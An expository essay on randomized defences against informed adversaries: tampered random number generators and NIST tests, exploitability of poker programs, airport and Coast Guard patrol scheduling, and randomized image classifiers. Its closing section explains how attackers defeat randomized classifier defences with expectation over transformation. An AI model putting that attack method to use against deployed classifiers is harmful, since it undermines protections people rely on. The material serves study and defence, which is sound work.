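People usually check a generator with a suite of 15 statistical tests from NIST, the US standards institute. One test checks whether ones and zeros are about equally common. The subtlest sign attack turns a one into a zero about once every 640 bits. NIST recommends using at least 100 bits for this test, and over that length the attack removes 0.16 ones on average. The number of ones in 100 truly random bits typically varies by about 5, so the test has almost no chance of detecting the attack.

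The attack removes about 1,560 ones in a million bits, while the normal variation is about 500. With sequences of that length, the altered generator passed the test in 299 of 1,000 runs, whereas NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980. Dahiya and colleagues found that the pass rate fell noticeably only above 100,000 bits, so the attack goes undetected when the tests are run at their minimum length.

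Dahiya and colleagues also ran a standard test for the bell curve on 5,000 of the finished Gaussian numbers. It easily detected the sign attack but missed the subtlest attack on the slice bits. They recommend testing both the raw bits and the finished numbers, with samples of about 100,000 for Gaussian noise. NIST (2022) has decided to revise its test suite. Its proposed changes include clearer guidance on using the tests and support for shorter sequences, in which the tests miss this attack.

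Passing such tests does not make a generator cryptographic. In *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, which sets out NIST's suite, Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) warn that no set of tests can replace expert attempts to break the generator. Dahiya and colleagues nevertheless describe NumPy's default generator, PCG64, as cryptographically secure. Prabhu and colleagues say that none of NumPy's generators is cryptographically secure. They seem to be right, because a cryptographic generator has to withstand every computationally feasible attack, not just 15 tests.

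An attacker can also make a generator's numbers predictable without changing their distribution. Dahiya and colleagues give the example of Dual EC, a generator that the US National Security Agency promoted for an official standard in the early 2000s. Researchers had doubts about it by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in its cryptography library. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the weakness, which had been part of the public design all along, was a deliberate back door.

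The altered version of NumPy would be easier to expose, because its code no longer matches the published design. Anyone could run the installed generator and a clean copy from the same seed, and the results would differ at the first flipped sign. Prabhu and colleagues found that most machine-learning libraries already include tests that check whether a known seed gives the expected output. But the developers run these tests on their own copies, which does not protect a user whose copy someone alters later.

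Prabhu and colleagues wrote RNGGuard, a program that replaces weak random number generators while PyTorch is running. This made training with differential privacy 16.5% slower. RNGGuard can also test the random numbers as PyTorch produces them. The basic version of this testing made training several times slower, but testing only every tenth sequence, in parallel with training, reduced the training time to about twice the normal time.

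## Poker programs whose strategy is known to the opponent

A program with perfect random numbers can still lose heavily if it draws from the wrong probabilities. Poker is good for measuring these losses because researchers can give an opponent the program's full strategy while keeping its cards and random draws hidden. They have done this with two-player (heads-up) Texas hold'em. In the limit version, where the rules fix the size of every bet and cap the number of raises, one program was almost impossible to exploit. In the no-limit version, where players can bet any number of chips up to all they have, leading tournament programs lost more to an informed opponent than they would have lost by folding every hand.

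Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before the deal, and the other player, the dealer, must bet half as much. The players swap roles after every hand. A player who always folds immediately loses 1,000 mbb on one hand and 500 on the next, an average of 750. Professionals hope to win about 50 mbb per hand from a weaker opponent.

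### Bluffing at a known rate

A poker strategy gives the probabilities of folding, calling and raising at every decision point. A decision point is defined by what the player knows, which is their own two cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. Limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

A good strategy has to mix its actions. Suppose the pot holds 2 chips and a player bets 1 more on the last round, with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. If a quarter of these bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins 3 chips a quarter of the time and loses 1 chip otherwise, for an average of 0. Calling and folding are equally good, so knowing the bluffing rate doesn't help the opponent. If 40% of the bets are bluffs, calling wins an average of 0.6 chips. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can fold every time, and the player wins nothing extra with strong hands.

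### How regret minimization produced Cepheus

In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program that had essentially solved limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how they built it. Two copies of the program played each other and gradually corrected their strategies using a method called counterfactual regret minimization.

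The regret for an action is how much more the player would have won by choosing it. Suppose a program plays rock in its first game of rock-paper-scissors and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so its total regret is now 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next game, it plays each in proportion to its total, choosing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. After every game, it adds the new regrets to these totals. The poker version keeps a separate total for each action at each decision point.

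If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose one copy averages u per game and the other −u, and neither could have gained more than ε extra per game by playing any single strategy throughout. Then a best response to the second copy's average strategy earns at most u + ε, and a best response to the first copy's earns at most −u + ε, so an opponent who spends half the time in each seat gains at most ε per game. As the copies continue to play, ε shrinks towards 0.

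Cepheus used a faster variant that goes through the whole game in every iteration and resets any negative total to zero. The reset lets the program use an action that has done badly again as soon as it becomes useful. Even after Bowling and colleagues removed equivalent situations, such as hands that differ only in the names of the suits, 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points remained. An ordinary implementation would have needed 262 terabytes of storage, which they compressed to about 11. They ran 1,579 iterations on 200 computers over 68.5 days.

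### An exploitability of 0.986

Bowling and colleagues then calculated how much Cepheus would lose to the best possible opponent, one who knows all of Cepheus's probabilities but not its cards or its next random draw. In principle, the calculation works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decision points, it uses the published probabilities and Cepheus's bets so far to work out how likely Cepheus is to hold each hand, then picks the action with the highest average winnings. Researchers long thought that this would take too much computation for limit hold'em, until a faster method appeared in 2011. Bowling and colleagues checked their implementation on small games and on simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate independently.

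The result was 0.986 mbb per hand. They had set a threshold of 1 mbb for calling the game "essentially" solved, based on whether a person could notice the difference from a perfect solution in a lifetime. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays N = 61,320,000 hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of

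5 / √N ≈ 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb.

A normally distributed result is more than 1.64 standard deviations above its average about one time in 20. Here, 1.64 standard deviations is about 1.05 mbb, which Bowling and colleagues rounded to 1. A program with an exploitability below this has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead after a lifetime of play against a perfect opponent.

Cepheus would lose about 60,000 big blinds on average over 70 years of play. But luck would typically move the total by about 39,000, so Cepheus would have about a 6% chance of finishing ahead. The threshold depends on how long people live and how fast they play. A thousand automated opponents could play the same number of hands in under four weeks.

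Cepheus's strategy is public, and Bowling and colleagues set up a website where visitors could inspect it and play against it. Visitors could see, for example, that when Cepheus is the dealer it opens with a call only 0.06% of the time. In about 3.6 million hands, they lost an average of 170 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues also ranked the visitors who had played at least 500 hands, using half of each player's hands for the ranking and the other half to measure the results. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb per hand. Few of these visitors are likely to have played anything like a best response, so the calculation, which covers every possible opponent, is much stronger evidence than the matches.

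The calculation assumes that Cepheus draws its actions at random. Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that a program that cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order plays each move with the right frequency but is still easy to exploit.

### Shrinking the no-limit game

The no-limit game used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for Cepheus's method. The leading programs in 2016 therefore solved a smaller game and used its solution to play the real one. In the smaller game, hands of similar strength and potential counted as the same hand, and players could bet only a few amounts, usually fractions of the pot. When an opponent in the real game bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of those.

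In the 2016 competition, these programs looked almost equally good. Baby Tartanian8, from Carnegie Mellon University, won. The next two programs, Slumbot and Act1, lost an average of 12 and 17 mbb per hand, respectively, in their matches. The margin in every match among the three was less than 24 mbb.

Tournament results can hide large weaknesses because the opponents don't know each other's strategies or look for flaws in them. Hyperborean 2009, an older limit program from the University of Alberta, lost only 19 mbb per hand to Cepheus but would have lost 441 to a best response. The 2008 version lost slightly more to Cepheus, 22.5, but would have lost only 267 to a best response. Neither a tournament opponent nor Cepheus is an adaptive attacker, in the sense that Carlini and colleagues use for classifiers.

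### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised an attacker that adapts to the program it faces. Calculating an exact best response is infeasible in the no-limit game, so their method, local best response, looks only one action ahead.

The attacker starts by listing the hands the program could hold. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, and 1,225 remain once the attacker excludes those containing its own cards. These are equally likely at first. Each time the program acts, the attacker applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each hand by the known probability that the program would act that way with it, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the program has a 20% chance of holding a strong hand, and it raises with 90% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones. If it raises, the chance of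 a strong hand becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%.

The attacker then works out its chance w of winning if nobody bets again, by going through every way the remaining shared cards could fall. If the pot holds P chips and calling costs c, the average value of calling is

wP − (1 − w)c.

For a bet of b chips on top of the call, the attacker uses the program's known probabilities to calculate f, the chance that the program will fold. It also calculates w′, its chance of winning against the hands that would not fold. The average value of the bet is

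fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(c + b)].

The attacker takes the action with the highest value and folds if none is above zero.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning, so checking is worth 4 chips. If the attacker bets 10, the program will fold half the time, and the attacker would win 30% of the time against the hands that the program would call with. The bet is then worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 chips. The attacker therefore bets, even though the program is more likely to have the better hand, because it can calculate how often the program will fold.

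This attacker follows the rules of poker and never sees the program's cards, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The bound can be loose because the attacker is greedy. Against a program that always calls, the best response waits for all the shared cards and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as it is ahead and earns only about 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two betting rounds, it earned about 49.

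### Worse than folding

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two earlier versions of Hyperborean. The attacker played 100,000 hands against each program with each set of permitted actions. The table shows its average winnings in mbb per hand. In the last two columns, the attacker could bet only in the last two rounds.

| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized or all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
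|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand to the most successful version of the attack, over four times the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand. Act1 had finished slightly behind Slumbot in the competition but lost less to the attacker. The attacker won less from Slumbot with 56 bet sizes than with two, again because it chooses its actions greedily.

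In the tests of both Cepheus and these programs, the opponent knew the program's probabilities but not its cards or its next random choice of action. For programs that choose at random how to interpret an unfamiliar bet, Lisý and Bowling estimated the probabilities from many sample actions, then drew the real action separately so that the samples revealed nothing about it. Better random numbers would not have helped the no-limit programs, because their probabilities were wrong.

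Some of the difference between 0.986 and several thousand comes from the games. A player can lose far more from a mistake in no-limit hold'em, where each player in the competition could bet up to 200 big blinds per hand. But a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb per hand in both games, and only the no-limit programs did worse than that.

### Grouped hands and missing bets

Lisý and Bowling traced most of the losses to the grouping of hands. The programs' simplified games almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so when the attacker made only those bets, the programs did not have to convert unfamiliar amounts. The programs had also more or less fully solved their simplified games, so the losses in the middle column come almost entirely from grouping. For Hyperborean 2014, Lisý and Bowling knew the exact list of bets. The attacker won 4,789 mbb per hand using only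 those bets and 4,675 using all 56 sizes, so unfamiliar bets did not increase the attacker's winnings.

A program that groups hands has to treat the best and worst hands in a group alike. It may call a large bet equally often with both, although it should call with the best and fold the worst. The attacker uses its exact cards to calculate its chances against every hand the program might hold, so it can choose bets that exploit these mistakes.

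Restricting the bets a program considers can also make it lose heavily. Lisý and Bowling tested a program called Full Cards that did not group hands but considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. The attacker lost 536 mbb per hand when it could use only those bets, but won 2,403 with 56 bet sizes. With limited memory, a developer can distinguish more hands or more bets, but not both. The tournament programs lost more from grouping hands than from restricting bets because they had saved most of their memory by grouping hands. A program that saved most of its memory by restricting bets would lose more to unfamiliar bets.

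### DeepStack

A program can avoid both shortcuts by working out its strategy during play, as DeepStack does (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). Each time DeepStack has to act, it uses regret minimization to solve the next part of the game, starting from the exact cards and bets on the table. A neural network estimates how much each possible hand is worth beyond that point. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes for itself, but it doesn't have to convert its opponent's bets into sizes it knows. An opponent with the code and trained network can still find DeepStack's probabilities by running the same calculation.

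Solving each part of a game separately can produce strategies that fail when combined. Schmid illustrates this with a variant of matching pennies. The first player hides a coin, and then a random public light decides the rule. The second player has to match the coin if the light is red and differ from it if the light is green. Always playing heads wins half the time whatever the first player does, and so does always playing tails. But a program that plays heads on red and tails on green loses every time to an opponent who hides tails.

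To prevent this, DeepStack tracks the probability that it holds each possible hand, given its earlier actions, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. Each new solution must keep the opponent's expected winnings from exceeding those amounts. Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method can get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, given enough computation and an accurate network. The proof doesn't fully apply to the program they tested, which considers only a few possible bets to save time.

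Local best response lost to DeepStack in all four reported settings, by between 383 and 775 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. DeepStack beat 33 professional players by an average of 486 mbb per hand over about 45,000 hands, after an adjustment for luck.

The failed attack suggests that DeepStack avoids the particular mistakes that made the tournament programs lose, but it does not show that DeepStack's exploitability is close to zero. An attacker may lose because it plays badly. Local best response lost 536 mbb per hand to Full Cards when both sides used only the bets Full Cards knew, although a full best response with the same bets would have won 90. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not prove DeepStack flawless and that a more sophisticated search might find weaknesses.

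### Learned attacks and newer programs

Training can produce a stronger attacker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, fix the strategy of the program under attack, which makes beating it an ordinary one-player learning problem. The attacker learns from repeated games, searches several moves ahead and estimates the program's hidden cards from its known probabilities. Unlike local best response, it needs no poker-specific rule of thumb.

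In hold'em, Timbers and colleagues tried this only on trivial strategies. Against a program that acted at random, the learned attacker won 99% of what a best response would have won, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a program that always called, the learned attacker won 69% and local best response won 99%. Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which is true of an opponent that always calls.

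Timbers and colleagues also tested a program trained by a standard learning method to play Leduc poker, a tiny game with six cards. The program was slightly more exploitable than a player acting at random. A near-equilibrium opponent won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from it, so much of the weakness would not have shown in an ordinary match. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports similar calculations for deliberately flawed Leduc players. One of them, a bluffer, could lose about a third more to a perfect opponent than a random player would.

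Learned attacks can also fail. In games without hidden cards, the method of Timbers and colleagues beat a strong Go program but not the later versions of their chess program. That program was not especially strong, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never found a first win to learn from.

More recent research still often relies on tiny games or matches between programs. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) criticize both practices in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. In a tiny game, a program succeeds by learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, whereas in a large game it has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen. Matches can mislead because one program may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.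 They released code that calculates exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of decision points, none of which is hold'em.

*BluffJAX* (2026) reports exploitability for Leduc and an even smaller poker game, but evaluates full hold'em programs by their results against another program. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses learned attackers against Solly, a program for the bluffing game liar's poker. The attackers' average winnings fell from about 1 unit per round early in Solly's training to about 0.25 later. The drop is encouraging, but a better attacker might win more.

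Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, tested a new program in full no-limit hold'em. After four days of learning by self-play, it roughly tied with a recent version of Slumbot over 900,000 hands, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb per hand. This result is little guide to its exploitability, since the 2016 version of Slumbot had also been competitive in matches. The paper also reports a local best response value of −1,623 mbb per hand, but the sign is ambiguous. If the value is the program's result, the program loses more than twice what it would by always folding. If it is the attacker's, the attack failed, as it did against DeepStack, and the program's true exploitability remains unknown.

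## Airport patrols drawn from a schedule that attackers can study

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) began using a program called ARMOR to choose at random where to set up road checkpoints. In November, they also started using it for patrols with dogs. ARMOR's designers assumed that attackers would watch the airport long enough to learn the probabilities it used. Police who guard an airport also have to estimate how much damage an attack would do and what the attackers want.

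### Committing to a mixed strategy

ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The defender commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the next draw, and chooses a best response.

Suppose one guard protects two terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at terminal 1 and 1 at terminal 2, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the guard is at terminal 1 with probability g, an attack there is worth 3(1 − g) on average, and an attack on terminal 2 is worth g. These are equal when g = 3/4, and the attacker then expects 0.75 at either terminal. The attacker could expect 1.5 at terminal 1 if the guard divided the time equally, or 1 at terminal 2 if the guard never left terminal 1.

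The guard could also spend three days at terminal 1 and every fourth day at terminal 2. The proportions are the same, but the attacker can wait for the fourth day and get 3. The LAX police used to do something similar, running one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010).

In a zero-sum game, a defender with the right mixed strategy loses nothing by publishing it. In other games, publishing can even help. Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the 2008 paper that introduced the system, give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

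| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays A, which gives the leader 1 more than B whatever the follower does. The follower responds with C, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader commits to tossing a fair coin between A and B, the follower expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so it plays D. The leader then averages 3.5. This works only if the follower knows about the commitment and believes it.

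### From payoffs to a daily schedule

For each road into the airport, ARMOR uses estimates of how much damage an attacker could do by that route and how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker, which depends on the traffic. It also assigns a probability to each of several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed terrorists. It then calculates the mixed strategy with the best average result for the police. The largest game for the dog patrols had 784 possible police actions, and each type of attacker could attack one of seven terminals or stay away. With four types, the calculation took up to 80 seconds.

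ARMOR then draws the schedule. In an example from Pita and colleagues, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and the program chooses roads A and B with probability 70%, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. Roads A and B therefore each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and road C 30%.

Officers can override the draw, for example when they have intelligence about a particular road. If they forbid a checkpoint on road C, the program always chooses A and B, so the choice is no longer random. ARMOR warns users about overrides that go against its probabilities but doesn't block them. Taylor and colleagues report that, in practice, the police did not change the recommended schedules.

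The system received a good deal of publicity, including on local television and in *Newsweek*. Taylor and colleagues welcomed the publicity as a deterrent and wrote that "knowing about the system does not reduce its effectiveness", which is close to Kerckhoffs's requirement.

### What the evaluations measured

Pita and colleagues first compared ARMOR's schedules with schedules that gave every option equal probability. On one Friday, six dog teams scheduled with equal probabilities scored −1.47, while three teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37 and six scored 4.50. These scores come from the same model that ARMOR used to find the best schedule, so its schedule was bound to score at least as well as any other. The size of the difference is informative only if the model's payoffs are right.

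Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory experiments in which people earned money for successful attacks in a pirates-and-treasure game that imitated an attack on an LAX terminal. ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules based on equal probabilities in every condition, whether the players could observe the defence perfectly, partly or not at all. These results are better evidence than the model's own scores, although paid volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

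Evidence from the airport is harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 16 handguns and several rifles in one stop. But nobody knows how many they would have found under the old schedule. The police had also received a larger budget and were running several checkpoints at once instead of one, so any increase in finds would not necessarily be due to the randomization. Pita and colleagues say that earlier arrests were not the result of a controlled experiment.

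Switching the system on and off on different days would provide a comparison, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. The comparison would still not measure deterrence, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided not to carry out.

A short record also makes it hard to tell whether the schedule followed the calculated probabilities. Pita and colleagues report that one checkpoint went unused in one week and accounted for 14% of the total in another. Their percentages are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 checkpoints a week. A checkpoint with a true share of 10% would be missing from 21 independent draws about 11% of the time.

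ARMOR's designers then built a similar program, IRIS, for US air marshals, which entered a pilot deployment in October 2009. Another, PROTECT, has scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. The paper *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) includes patrol records from before and after the program was introduced. Before, the boats made few patrols on one day of the week and many on another, and didn't visit the more valuable targets consistently. Both patterns disappeared afterwards.

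A Coast Guard team that played attackers also judged that deterrence had improved. Crews reported more illicit activity, with no increase in resources. However, the same team had given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, and Shieh and colleagues credit the improvement to the guidance and the program together. The Coast Guard considered the program a success in Boston. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (2013) describes a further evaluation in New York, and The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* covers the program's use in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

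One Coast Guard user suspected a fault because PROTECT had started no patrols at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. The program picked starting times uniformly at random. With 60 patrols and 24 possible hours, each hour has about an 8% chance of not being picked, so a fair draw would miss about two hours on average.

### When the defender is wrong about the attacker

ARMOR's payoffs came from interviews with experts. Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary errors in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. They tested one kind of error by multiplying all the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is weak evidence about the effect of errors that make one target look more important than another.

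Some errors are harmless. In the example with two terminals, suppose the defender would also lose 3 at terminal 1 and 1 at terminal 2. If the guard is at terminal 1 three quarters of the time, the defender loses 0.75 on average from an attack on either terminal, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker prefers. Shieh and colleagues modelled Boston as a zero-sum game and found that adding random errors to the attacker's payoffs improved the defender's average result, because the attacker sometimes passed over the target that would have hurt the defender most.

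But a defender who relies on knowing what the attacker wants can lose heavily if that belief is wrong. Suppose the defender's losses are still 3 and 1, but the defender believes that the attacker values terminal 1 at 1 and terminal 2 at 3. The best schedule would then guard terminal 1 slightly more than a quarter of the time. An attacker with those values would slightly prefer terminal 2, even though it is guarded almost three quarters of the time, and the defender would lose only about 0.25 on average. An attacker who wants to do the most damage would choose terminal 1, and the defender would lose about 2.25 on average. The safe schedule would lose an average of 0.75 against either attacker.

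ARMOR's model is not zero-sum, since an attacker may gain publicity even from a failed attack, so its schedules could contain mistakes of this kind. Even in a zero-sum game, misjudging the damage from an attack increases the defender's losses. If the defender would actually lose 3 from a successful attack on terminal 2, the schedule that guards it a quarter of the time has an expected loss of 2.25 there, compared with 1.5 under an equal division.

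PROTECT makes a different assumption, that attackers often choose badly. In its model, called quantal response, the probability of an attack on target i is proportional to

e^(λGᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the attacker's average gain from that target. If λ is 0, the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows, the attacker becomes more likely to pick the best target. After talking to Coast Guard experts, Shieh and colleagues settled on a plausible range of 0.5 to 4 and used 1.5. At that value, the attacker is about 4.5 times as likely to choose a target that is worth one unit more than another.

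In simulations, PROTECT's schedule did better throughout this range than a schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker. It can't do better against a perfectly rational attacker, because in a zero-sum game the other schedule has the best possible worst case. Shieh and colleagues note that PROTECT's schedule typically leaves one target where the defender does worst, and an attacker with the published probabilities could find it. So PROTECT probably does better against ordinary attackers but is easier for an attacker who studies the design to exploit.

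### What one visible guard reveals

These calculations assume that the attacker sees nothing of the day's draw before attacking, but guards and checkpoints are usually visible.

Suppose two guards protect four equally valuable terminals, and a fair coin toss sends them either to terminals 1 and 2 or to terminals 3 and 4. Each terminal then has a guard half the time, but an attacker who knows the two pairings can always find an unguarded terminal by checking terminal 1. If a guard is there, terminals 3 and 4 are unguarded. If not, the attacker can attack terminal 1.

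Another way is to choose among all six pairs of terminals with equal probability. Each terminal still has a guard half the time. If terminal 1 has a guard, the pair can now be {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {1, 4}, so each other terminal has a guard with probability 1/3. An attacker who sees a guard at terminal 1 can attack another terminal and succeed with probability 2/3. An attacker who sees that terminal 1 is empty can attack it and always succeed. The average probability of success is 5/6, compared with 1/2 for an attacker who sees nothing.

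No schedule can prevent this kind of leak completely, because a guard in one place can't be in another. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* that if the defender uses all its guards, observing any target that is guarded only some of the time reduces the attacker's total uncertainty about the others on average. In the example, the attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty about each of the other three terminals. Looking at terminal 1 reduces the total from 3 bits to about 2.75 if all six pairs are possible, and to 0 if only two are.

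*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows how much depends on knowing where the attacker is looking. In one example, two guards again protect four terminals. The defender gains 1 from an attack on terminal 1 or 2 if it has a guard, and loses 2 if it doesn't. At terminals 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 or loses 1. Without a leak, the defender does best by guarding each of the first two terminals with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of 0.

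The table compares three schedules. The first chooses {1, 2} with probability 2/3 and {3, 4} with probability 1/3. The second has the same coverage but uses all six pairs, with probabilities of 10/27 for {1, 2}, 1/27 for {3, 4} and 4/27 for each of the other four. The third is the best schedule if the attacker watches terminal 1. It always places one guard there and sends the other to terminal 2 with probability 5/9, or to terminal 3 or 4 with probability 2/9 each. Xu and colleagues calculated the results for an attacker who watches terminal 1, and the same method gives those for terminal 3.

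| Schedule | Attacker sees nothing | Attacker watches terminal 1 | Attacker watches terminal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed pairs | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| All six pairs | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Designed for a leak at terminal 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.22 |

The third schedule is by far the best if the attacker watches terminal 1, but it does worse than the second if the attacker watches terminal 3 or sees nothing. An attacker could exploit this by spreading a false rumour about which terminal is under observation. Computing the best schedule also appears infeasible when any of many targets might leak, because Xu and colleagues proved that an important step in the calculation is at least as hard as a problem with no known fast solution.

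### Choosing the schedule with the most entropy

Both papers recommend a schedule that doesn't depend on guessing where the leak is. The defender first calculates the best coverage as if there were no leak. Many mixed strategies give the same coverage, and the defender uses the one with the most entropy. If p_S is the probability of choosing the set of targets S, this means maximizing

−Σ p_S log₂ p_S

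while keeping each target's total coverage fixed. If the attacker sees nothing, the schedule is exactly as good as any other with that coverage. The defender can also keep its existing software for calculating the coverage.

When guards can go anywhere, the solution gives each target a weight and makes the probability of guarding a set of targets proportional to the product of their weights. A program can draw from this distribution without listing all the sets by deciding on one target at a time. Suppose there are two guards and four equally weighted terminals, and the program starts with terminal 4. Three of the six possible pairs include that terminal, so the program puts a guard there with probability 1/2. If it does, one guard remains for three terminals, so terminal 3 gets that guard with probability 1/3. The program continues until both guards are placed.

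To save computation, older methods looked for a mixed strategy that used few different schedules. In tests with 100 flights, the standard air marshal algorithm used an average of 53 schedules, while the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different schedules in 100,000 draws.

The difference matters more when guards move, because their position at one time limits where they can be later. In an example from the 2017 paper, two rangers patrol four areas of a nature reserve in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, using only three schedules. A poacher who checks a single area in the morning can always identify an area that will be empty in the afternoon. With maximum entropy and longer patrols, the rangers' starting positions reveal little about where they will end up. In simulations with nine areas and nine time periods, an attacker who saw six areas at the start gained only slightly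 more than one who saw none.

A less random schedule sometimes does better than the most random one. In the example with unequal terminals, the maximum-entropy schedule averages −0.91 whether the attacker watches terminal 1 or terminal 3, slightly worse than the −0.89 of the second schedule in the table. The schedule designed for a leak at terminal 1 does much better if the leak is there. In the 2017 paper's tests, such tailored schedules won only when the defender knew exactly which target the attacker could see, and lost when the defender was wrong about the target or the attacker had invented the leak.

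Maximum entropy also fails to prevent much of the damage from a leak. In the 2015 paper's tests with payoffs from LAX, a leak caused about 65% as much loss under even the optimal schedule as under the traditional method. In random games where any target might leak, maximum entropy came close to the optimum, but even the optimum lost about half as much as the traditional method. A defender who can hide the guards until the attacker has committed to a target avoids these losses.

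Drawing from the maximum-entropy distribution can also take too much computation. Xu and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is intractable in general when guards move, even with only two time periods. They found fast methods for two practical cases, a small number of patrols and air marshals on round trips. For other cases, they proposed an approximate method that usually did slightly worse. PROTECT uses a simpler version of the idea, choosing with equal probability among patrols that visit the same areas and carry out the same activities in a different order. In January 2018, Xu and colleagues reported that their own method was in pre-deployment testing for the US air marshals' scheduling software.

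## Image classifiers that randomize every query

Before processing an image, a classifier might resize or crop it by a random amount, add noise, or pick one of several trained models at random. Unlike the positions of airport guards, these choices can stay hidden after they are made. The operator can publish everything except the next draw, which is new for every image. These defences therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle, but many failed once attackers took the published probabilities into account.

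### Random transformations

An adversarial example depends on small, coordinated changes to many pixels. Resizing or cropping the image might disrupt these changes, and an attacker who doesn't know the next transformation can't allow for it exactly. A defence by Cihang Xie and colleagues (2018) randomly resized and padded each image, and took second place in a robustness competition at NeurIPS 2017. But Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the defence's designers had not tested it against attackers who knew the transformations.

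The Barrage of Random Transforms, from 2019, went much further. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), it picks transformations at random from groups such as JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and colour changes, then applies them in a random order with random settings. Choosing and ordering five of ten transformations gives 30,240 possible sequences, before counting the settings. Its designers claimed that its accuracy under attack was 24 times that of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples.

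### Expectation over transformation

An attacker with a copy of an ordinary classifier can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The attacker repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the error, keeping the total change too small for a person to notice. Random transformations disrupt this attack because the gradient computed under one transformation may point in the wrong direction for the next.

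Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the standard answer in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Suppose x is the original image, y its correct label and δ the attacker's alteration. The classifier f first applies a transformation t drawn from the published distribution T, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes the average loss,

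E_{t∼T} ℓ(f(t(x + δ)), y).

This method, called expectation over transformation, doesn't require the attacker to know which transformations the defender draws. At each step, the attacker draws some transformations from T on their own computer, calculates the gradient for each and moves in the average direction. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

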